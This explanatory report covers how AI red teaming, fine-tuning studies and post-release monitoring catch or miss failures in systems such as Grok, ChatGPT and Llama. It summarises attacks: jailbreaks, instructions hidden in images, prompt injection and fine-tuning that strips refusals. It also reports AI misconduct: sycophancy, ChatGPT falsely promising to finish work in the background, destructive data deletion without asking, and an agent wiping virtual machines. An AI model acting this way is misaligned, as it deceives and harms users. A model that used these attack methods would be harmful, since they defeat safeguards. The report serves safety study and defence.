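The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the problem to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. The revised instructions still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. On this view, testing would have helped only if xAI had been willing to change its aims for the product in response to the results.

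A red team could easily have exposed the behaviour by giving the complete bot a few extremist threads. It also had reason to try, because Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after an earlier change on 14 May, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". xAI then promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's instructions without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the office of Senator John Hickenlooper, lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether tests before either update had shown signs of antisemitism. Nobody schedules a red-team exercise for a change they do not know they are making, so catching an unintended update takes an automatic test that runs whenever the live bot changes.

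### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Some failures occur without any change to the system. After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

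OpenAI does not say who first noticed the problem or whether it had tested long conversations before release. Single-prompt tests could be accurate for short exchanges and still miss the problem.

OpenAI tried to fix the problem in several steps. A week later, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that a later update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies falling short of the company's mental-health standards by 65 per cent in production traffic. In May 2026, almost nine months after the first statement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that, in tests of long conversations, further changes had raised the model's rate of safe responses by 50 per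 cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others.

OpenAI does not give the rates, but the model must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests before the changes, whether the 50 per cent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. OpenAI designed these tests to be challenging, so the failure rate on them is not the rate in ordinary use.

A red team could have found this weakness by holding long conversations, though it would have covered fewer topics. Software can do some of this testing. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. But simulated users tend to be more polite and cooperative than real ones, so they may be a poor guide to how often distressed people encounter the failure.

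### Incident reports and missing successes

Incident reports can show what caused a failure, but not how often testing fails, because the failures that testing prevents never become incidents.

Suppose a company's releases would cause *F* failures if nobody tested them. Testing prevents a share *c* of these, and the public learns about a share *r* of the rest. The number of public incidents is then

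*F*(1 − *c*)*r*

The number of publicly known incidents does not, on its own, show how effective testing was. If the public learns about half of the failures that get through, four known incidents mean that about eight got through. Testing could have prevented 8 failures out of 16, making it 50 per cent effective, or 792 out of 800, making it 99 per cent effective.

Some failures are also more likely to become public than others. Anyone on X could see Grok praising Hitler. Sycophancy is easier to miss, since the people who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. A company has more reason to publish an explanation once users have noticed a problem, and it may prefer to describe the cause as narrow and already fixed.

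To estimate *c*, a company would need to record the failures it prevented as well as those it missed. If testing stopped 40 failures before release and 10 reached users, it prevented 80 per cent of the known failures. OpenAI reports that it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it does not report how many candidate updates its tests stopped.

### How a test result goes out of date

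A red team tests a system as it exists at the time, using the attacks known then, so any of the changes below can make its results out of date.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Calculator hacking first appeared when OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 |
| Instructions | Old lines in Grok's instructions led it to echo extremist posts |
| Servers and supporting software | Claude wrote stray Thai characters because some servers had the wrong settings |
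| Tools | An email assistant that gains permission to send messages can leak private data, where before it could only display a malicious link |
| Memory | OpenAI found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse |
| Retrieved data | Grok reads the posts it replies to, and every thread is different |
| Users | By 2025, more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier |
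| Attack methods | New attacks raised the rate at which CAISI could hijack the same agent from 11 to 81 per cent |

The data a system retrieves, its users and the methods used to attack it can all change without the developer doing anything. Because the version number stays the same, people may not realise that an earlier test result no longer applies.

A finding that a system is secure becomes less informative as attackers learn more, because a new attack can overturn it. New attacks do not invalidate the discovery of a vulnerability, so a recorded attack remains useful for testing later versions.

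Developers cannot repeat every test after every change, so they have to judge which results a change might affect. Removing an assistant's permission to send email, for example, is unlikely to make it more willing to explain how to commit a crime. But these judgements can be wrong. OpenAI expected the April update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

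### Safety before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can measure the effect of a change directly by running the same safety test before and after it. This avoids the selection problem with incidents, provided they report every result. Many researchers have made this comparison for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular task.

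Often, the organisation that fine-tunes a model is not the one that red-teamed it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covers fine-tuned versions of small open-weight models shared on the website Hugging Face. Some were for coding or cybersecurity, and others had been deliberately changed to stop refusing requests. Tests of the original models do not show how these versions behave.

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could make it follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on popular datasets not designed to cause harm also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but to a lesser extent.

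Recent experiments have found the same effect in newer models, although these are still much smaller than the leading ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights.

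| Llama 3.1 8B | Complied with harmful requests | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The full fine-tuning that produced the 75.4 per cent figure also clearly damaged the model's general knowledge. With 5,000 examples, the model's MMLU score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a developer who checked its abilities would probably have rejected it. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because that model kept most of its knowledge and still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

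A perfect safety score before fine-tuning gave little protection. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of the model extra safety training, and neither then complied with any harmful request in the test. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised their compliance rates to 85.7 and 59.6 per cent. The first copy, which had received less extra training, now complied more often than the ordinary model.

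Once found, the damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one copy's compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognising them to refusing.

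They also copied the final layer's internal state from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9 per cent of its original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence of where the damage occurred than it seems, because a model calculates its next word almost directly from the final layer. Copying that layer's state should restore most of the behaviour even if the damage occurred in earlier layers.

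The size of the effect varies greatly. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's average refusal rate across seven safety benchmarks.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
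| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code barely affected Qwen3 but removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals, so the kind of data alone does not predict the damage. Each result comes from a single run. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which offers commercial licences for SafeTune, its software for finding and repairing such damage.

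Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much less damage to safety. They argue that researchers often choose arbitrary training settings, whereas practitioners choose those that make a model best at its task. They used LoRA to train four models on mathematics, science and reading questions with checkable answers. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data, then recovered. By the end, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and a 4-billion-parameter model was safer. Only the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, produced more harmful answers on average.

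These findings conflict less than they appear to. Seth and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so they may have measured safety near its lowest point. Their models also lost little safety from training on mathematics, and most of the large drops came from kinds of data that Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not include in their accuracy-based tests. But the number of passes cannot explain the whole difference, because Guo and colleagues trained for five passes and still found a large loss with LoRA.

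Measurement errors may explain some of the rest. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with a single letter or word sometimes answered harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Refusal rates have a similar problem, because a nonsensical answer is harmless but doesn't count as a refusal. For example, one medical model in the SafeTune study answered a question about stealing controlled drugs by repeating a stock sentence about regulations.

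Safety results also depend on the choice of test. After fine-tuning on medical data, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could produce surprisingly different safety scores.

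The studies also disagree about which models lose the most safety after fine-tuning. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning sometimes improved safety and sometimes reduced it. Gemma was the only model family with a significant average decline, and Llama was the most robust. In the SafeTune experiments, both Llama models lost more safety than Gemma on every kind of data they had in common. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model family's reputation and has to test the version it plans to release.

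General safety tests may miss failures specific to a model's use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On prompts meant to draw out unfair lending decisions, its refusal rate fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent.

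The model refused very few of these prompts even before fine-tuning, though Seth and colleagues call the drop in refusals a collapse. All the lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test probably had 24 prompts, with refusals falling from two to none. The rise in biased justifications, from 16 answers to 23, is stronger evidence of damage, but 16 was already far too many for a lender. A red team that tried loan applications on the original model could have warned the developer before any fine-tuning. The general tests gave little sign of trouble before or after fine-tuning.

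## What red teamers report about their own work

A red team's finding can prevent a failure only if someone with authority over the product acts on it. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Companies usually make such decisions in private, so interviews are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI.

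### Late tests and unwelcome findings

The researchers used two interviews to refine their questions and then held 15 more, which lasted 46 minutes on average. Six of these 15 participants worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and four worked for outside testing firms or on government projects. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. The researchers recruited people through social networks and asked them to recommend others.

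Ren and colleagues report that red teaming often began only after developers had built the software (11 participants), and sometimes just before release (4 participants). They don't say how many people these counts are out of. The counts add up to 15, so everyone in the main interviews may have described late testing, but some people could be in both counts. Neither count estimates how often companies test late.

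By that stage a repair can be expensive, and several participants described pressure not to find too much. One contractor's team attacked a weather prediction product and paused the sensors connected to it. Managers first thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might be useful for social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. They may have had good reason to stop a test that could pause sensors, but stopping it did not fix the flaw, which the contractor said was in the system's architecture, where the defenders had no means of fixing it.

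Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. The same contractor described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. An engineer testing a virtual try-on app said that its early results did not meet Apple's App Store standards. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The director cannot waive an outside requirement like Apple's, which makes a finding based on it harder to dismiss.

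Some employers limited what testers looked for before testing began. A tester at a social media company checked a chatbot's comments against an assigned part of a keyword list. Another tester, invited to examine a government chatbot, worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. A team working from a list can follow its instructions fully and still miss any harm that involves none of the listed words.

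Working closely with developers had mixed effects. Some testers proposed fixes for the problems they found, which speeds up repairs. But one participant thought that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways. In another team, a manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had already fixed them, though only a retest could confirm that.

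### One side of each dispute

These accounts show how a problem can go unfixed after testers find it, but not how often that happens. Ren and colleagues heard the testers' side of each dispute, and a manager might have described the same decision as a sensible choice between risks. Interviews also cannot establish that a halted test led to harm in production. Establishing that would require a company's records of each finding, the decision about it, any repair and retest, and later incidents.

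People who agree to an interview may also differ from those who refuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, researchers asked to interview 76 people who had built or used collections of red-team prompts. Only 3 of the 16 from industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students.

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only on single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message and the test ends. Such tests would not detect safeguards weakening over a long conversation, as ChatGPT's did. But the study had few participants from industry, so it is weak evidence of how companies test their own products.

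### Public reports and what they leave out

Published reports avoid some of the problems of memory and recruitment, but companies choose what goes into them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises. Five were companies' tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

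All six exercises found problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision not to release the model, but developers proposed or made other changes in response. A company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it, so a search of public reports would tend to miss cases where red teaming stopped a release.

The exercises otherwise had little in common. Some focused on a specific concern, such as national security, while others covered anything "harmful". Two lasted six or seven months before release, but crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, leaving harder ones unexplored.

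Only half the reports gave specific examples of the harmful behaviour, though one exercise released all 38,961 of its attacks. None gave the full cost. The reports also often omitted details of the repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether developers had adequately addressed the testers' findings. Withholding a working attack can be justified, but the case for withholding the cost or a list of untested risks is weaker.

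Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", a display of security that provides little of it. They object to this use of red teaming, much as CSET warns against treating its results as guarantees. They consider existing red-teaming evaluations necessary but perhaps insufficient, and acknowledge that companies may do effective red teaming without disclosing it.

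In Microsoft's account, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the company's red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. They defend the work with examples that a standard test could easily miss. One model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers placed the same kind of instructions on top of an image. The testers also pose as people in distress, and have checked an image generator for gender bias by requesting each picture 50 times without specifying anyone's gender.

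Microsoft's red team says that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" because people make mistakes, a sufficiently well-funded attacker can defeat any system, and society's rules for acceptable behaviour change. The team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. It hopes that prompt injection will be contained as engineers have largely contained the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers commonly exploited in the early 2000s.

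The paper is good evidence that an experienced team finds varied and serious problems, but it is less informative about whether those problems get fixed. Only one of its five case studies, on a video-processing product, describes a completed repair, and the paper does not report how many findings the product teams fixed. Microsoft may have an excellent record of fixing them, but readers cannot check it.

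### Instructions, access and repeatability

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. If two teams would find different things in the same system, a short list of findings may reflect the team as much as the system. Bengio and colleagues add that teams outside a company often have limited access but may notice things that insiders do not.

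Instructions are one cause of variation that researchers can isolate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found wide differences in their instructions. They then adapted five sets of instructions written for human testers into 45 versions. An AI attacker followed each version against five open-weight models, using the same attack method throughout. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, according to an AI judge.

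| Kind of harm | Broad instruction | Narrower instruction | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The effect of a more specific instruction depended on the harm and the model. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, the attacker succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when told to look for physical harm in general, 5.1 per cent when told to look for loss of life, and 5.3 per cent when the instructions also emphasised making ricin, a poison. A team looking only for deadly harms would therefore get a more reassuring result than one looking for physical harm of any kind.

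Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which changed them by 1.31. These factors would raise a 17 per cent success rate to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The comparison is rough because it is based on three kinds of harm and five models. The judge also counted all successes equally, regardless of severity, so a broad instruction may have succeeded partly by drawing out milder content.

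The attackers in this experiment were language models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. Still, the result supports the recommendation that testers publish or at least describe their instructions. Without that information, readers cannot know which harms the team had reason to look for.

### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming starts too late if the model is already finished, because many failures begin with earlier decisions or arise when the model interacts with other parts of a system. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During design, it would examine how the parts might fail together. Later, it would check whether the people running the system would notice if it gradually got worse.

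The failures at Anthropic and xAI in 2025 fit this argument, since the faults were in servers, supporting software and instructions. People reviewing the design could hardly have predicted which of Anthropic's servers would get the wrong settings, but they could have asked how the company would find out if some servers began giving worse answers than others.

Majumdar and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not report an experiment comparing it with ordinary red teaming. They acknowledge that it would require organisational changes and new tools, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. Their criticism also applies less to teams that already attack complete products. Microsoft, for example, found the outdated video component by testing the software around a model.

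### What more time, access and authority could change

Even a well-run exercise would have some limits, because testers cannot try every input, foresee every future use or keep attackers from learning. People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and more testing will not settle a disagreement about values.

To reduce the pressure to let defenders win, a company could start testing during design, let the red team report to someone outside the product team, and require a written reason for releasing a product with a serious finding unresolved. Feffer and colleagues point out in a 2024 review that internal teams may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while external teams often lack the power to block one. Using both kinds of team would help only if the company also had to disclose their recommendations and its response.

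Staffing depends partly on money and partly on how employers treat testers. Participants in the Chinese study said that most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who reviewed violent or pornographic output. One described men leaving this work and managers gradually assigning it to women. When testers leave, the team loses their experience. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) observes that hiring more testers or repeating an exercise may not widen its coverage if the company chooses the team in the same way.

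Automation can relieve the shortage of time. Eleven of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a newer system that takes objectives in plain language and sets up the attacks itself. Its builders report that it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, without anyone writing code, and classified 232 findings as critical.

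Testing can find failures faster than engineers can fix them. If each of the 232 critical findings took an engineer one day to confirm and repair, those three hours of testing would create about a year's work. Many of the findings probably share a cause, which would shorten the list of repairs, but someone has to establish that before deciding what to fix.

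## What testing and monitoring after release add

A test result goes out of date as a system and its attackers change, and the usual remedy is to keep testing. When NIST announced Vassilev's theorem in June 2026, it also published his advice for replacing a "one and done" approach to security. He recommended that red teams constantly search for new attacks, so that they find them before criminals do, and that developers keep updating their guardrails against the attacks the red teams find. He also advised developers to expect some attacks to succeed, and to plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly.

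That advice is about attackers, but developers also need to catch failures that ordinary users run into by accident. The common measures address different weaknesses of testing before release.

| Measure | What happens | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting after changes | Developers rerun tests on each new version | Old results may not apply to the new version |
| Continuous automated red teaming | Software keeps generating new attacks | Attackers change their methods |
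| Bug bounties | A company pays outsiders who report flaws | A small team can share blind spots |
| Staged release | A few users get the system first | Tests differ from real use |
| Monitoring of live traffic | People or software examine real conversations | Testers look for failures they can imagine |
| Limits on the system | An agent cannot, for example, delete files without permission | Some failures get past every test |

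### Searching real conversations for unknown failures

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used changes in users' moods to look for failures it had not anticipated. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this, and picked out those in which the user's mood had worsened. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence. Finally, models grouped the problems to reveal common patterns.

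Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A tester who read only the macro might well have accepted it. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

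To check the judges, OpenAI used them to compare models whose differences were already well known. The results showed, for example, that GPT-5 sounded less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that the judges detect real patterns, though it doesn't show how many unknown patterns they miss.

Stronger models made better judges. Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of production and red-team conversations, in which problems were more common than in live traffic. GPT-5 outperformed o3, which outperformed o1, both at matching human experts' severity ratings and at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Longer reasoning also helped, but less. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so its judges may now be better still.

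Sheahan does not report how often violations occur, what share of them the method finds in live traffic, or whether OpenAI fixed the problems. The missing rates matter. If the user's mood worsens in 5 per cent of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, a search limited to them would miss about 90 per cent of the conversations with violations.

The method is also poorly suited to failures that people enjoy. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed to please many of its early users, so their moods might not have revealed the problem. Some discoveries also depend on luck. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges found ChatGPT polishing a possible scam message that asked someone for a gift card, because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own.

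### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

*ReSI* (2026) describes a way to automate both red teaming and repair. In each round, the system attacks the current model with several methods and collects the attacks that succeed. It then tests combinations of attack data and training methods in small pilot runs and refines the most promising ones at full scale. The resulting model becomes the target of the next round. The system looks for an update that makes the model more resistant to the attacks while preserving its existing safety behaviour and general abilities. This is meant to reduce the risk that a repair causes new failures, but it works only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure.

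There is evidence that such rounds make models safer. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's break-fix cycle significantly reduced the harmful content its Phi-3 models produced in a range of scenarios. *ARES* (2026), which describes an automated method of red teaming and repair, reports that red teaming had a success rate of 63.5 per cent against the original model and 4.3 per cent against the repaired one.

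That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts. Another red team might also find weaknesses that this one missed. Many of the remaining failures were in cases where people could disagree about what counted as harmful, and *ARES* warns that trying to remove them all tends to make a model refuse far too many harmless requests.

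Progress against one kind of misuse may not extend to others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared two versions of xAI's Grok by searching for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as methods that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one field of misuse. With expert guidance, the search found such jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other field, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, which a developer who retested only the biology safeguards would have missed.

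The same searches found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks before GPT-5.6's launch. OpenAI's fixes and the extra information UK AISI's testers had may each explain part of the difference, but one continuing programme's failure to find universal jailbreaks is no reason to stop the others.

### Bounties and early users

A permanent bounty gives outsiders a reason to keep looking for weaknesses after the red team has finished. The extra time can matter a lot, since nobody beat Anthropic's week-long public challenge until its last two days. Participants in Anthropic's later bounties found high-risk attacks on each new version of its classifiers.

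The problems that bounty hunters look for depend on what the company will pay for. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes Google's programme as covering prompt injection and attempts to extract a model's weights, and OpenAI's as focused on security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interfaces. A model's tendency to flatter users would probably fall outside both. Anthropic's bounty for model safety was open only to people the company invited. Bounties can cover other harms, as Twitter showed in 2021 when it offered one for finding bias in its image-cropping software.

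Staged release also brings in more people, but most of them are using the product, not testing it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work by Solaiman, who described a range of release options from keeping a model private to publishing everything. It also summarises Shevlane's proposal that developers offer powerful abilities through interfaces they control. With such an interface, a developer can monitor use and withdraw access. The developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

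To see what staging gains, suppose a service handles *N* requests a day and sends a share *s* of them to the new version, which fails at rate θ. The developer notices each failure with probability *r*, acts after noticing *k* of them, and then needs *L* days to fix the problem. The expected number of failures before the fix is

*k*/*r* + θ*sNL*

A staged release reduces only the number of failures that occur while the developer is working on the fix. For example, a service might handle 10 million requests a day and fail on 1 in 100,000. The developer notices a tenth of the failures, starts on a fix after noticing five, and needs two days to finish it. About 50 failures therefore occur before work on the fix starts, whether or not the release is staged. With a full release, about 200 more occur during the fix, for a total of about 250. If only 1 per cent of requests go to the new version,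 about 2 more occur, for a total of about 52.

But with a staged release, detection takes about 50 days instead of half a day. A one-week trial would produce around seven failures, the developer would probably notice one or none of them, and the full release would go ahead. Staging is therefore most useful when the trial is long or the monitoring is good.

Real trials missed both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Anthropic's three bugs of 2025, though a problem caught in a trial seldom becomes news.

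Companies can also choose early users based on how they will use the model. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview first to selected organisations so they could use its hacking skills to secure their software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study this kind of release. In its analysis, a public release gives the new system to defenders and attackers at once, while an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind. The benefit of the early release depends more on the gap in ability between the two generations than on how capable the new one is. This result is calculated from how attackers and defenders might behave, so it cannot show how many attacks an actual staged release prevented.

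### More tests, imperfect graders and private conversations

Even daily testing checks only a sample of requests. Suppose a developer samples 3,000 new requests from real use each day for a year, and the model handles all of them correctly. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 365,000, so a service with 10 million requests a day could still have 27 failures daily. If the developer changes the model every 30 days, each version gets only 90,000 tests, and the limit rises to 333 failures a day. Earlier results may still be informative if the change was small, but the developer has to justify assuming that it was.

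Rerunning the same 3,000 prompts can also show that an update has brought back an old failure, but it will not reveal a kind of failure that none of the prompts can trigger.

Monitoring covers far more conversations, but even a good grader can raise too many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, and the grader catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If half the conversations in a test set contained violations, 99 per cent of the same grader's flags would be correct. Sheahan's results for the judges have this limitation because problems were more common in the test set than in production.

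Grouping similar flags, as OpenAI did, can make reviewing them manageable, because a person can check a few examples from each group. But a failure that occurs only once or twice may never form a group.

Privacy limits who can do this work. OpenAI's judges could read conversations only from users who allowed it, and those users may use ChatGPT differently from those who refused. Outsiders usually see even less. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The evaluators should also get the model's written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than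 30 business days. But this access does not include users' conversations, so the evaluators can attack the model themselves but cannot check what it has told other people.

### Harms that people can undo

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened. Even if a developer noticed every failure, acted on the first one and fixed it instantly (*k* = *r* = 1 and *L* = 0), the formula for staged release would still give exactly one failure.

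For many failures, it is acceptable to find the problem only after it has occurred. A shop can refund a wrong order, and OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o about a day after deciding to act. Fast recovery limits the total harm because most of it would have come from the failure happening again. It is less helpful to a person who has already followed bad advice, and it cannot help someone who has died.

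Even a monitor that works perfectly can detect a catastrophic failure too late, because the first occurrence may do all the damage. Illinois's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the factors that make a risk systemic under the EU code include damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and harm that may develop faster than anyone can respond.

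Monitoring can still help if it detects preparations for a serious crime. Planning one may take many conversations, and a developer who notices an early conversation may be able to close the account or alert the authorities. Near misses can also reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. This depends on some delay between the model's failure and the harm, which testers cannot assume with an agent that acts on its own.

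Limits on what a system can do help even when nobody notices the failure in time. If the Excel macro had saved a copy first, the user could have recovered the data. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been required to ask before deleting a virtual machine, it could not have wiped the wrong three unnoticed. Such limits make an agent slower and sometimes less useful, so developers have to choose which actions to restrict. They also offer little protection when the answer itself is dangerous, because a person who has read instructions for a weapon can't be made to forget them.

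Developers also have to check that the limits they set work. Trying to reach an outside website before each of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises could have exposed the misconfiguration that left internet access open.

### How often the rules require a check

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The table compares what the four require of the largest developers.

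| Rules | Regular checks | When a model changes | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Review of the company's safety framework at least every 12 months, and an updated report on its most capable models at least every 6 months, with exceptions | Full risk assessment before release, if a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
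| New York | Yearly framework update, and summaries of risks from internal use every 3 months | Published report before or at release of a substantially modified model | None required |
| Illinois | From 2028, yearly framework review and yearly audit | Published report before or at release of a substantially modified model | Yearly from 2028 |
| White House accord | No interval reported | No trigger reported | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

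The EU code goes furthest in linking reassessment to changes, such as further training, new tools, more computing power when the model answers, and new uses. But the company initially judges whether a change is large enough to matter. Serious incidents, near misses, and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate can also require a reassessment. Between full assessments, companies are supposed to run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance. The code lists bug bounties and user feedback as examples of monitoring after release, and gradually widening access as an example of a safeguard.

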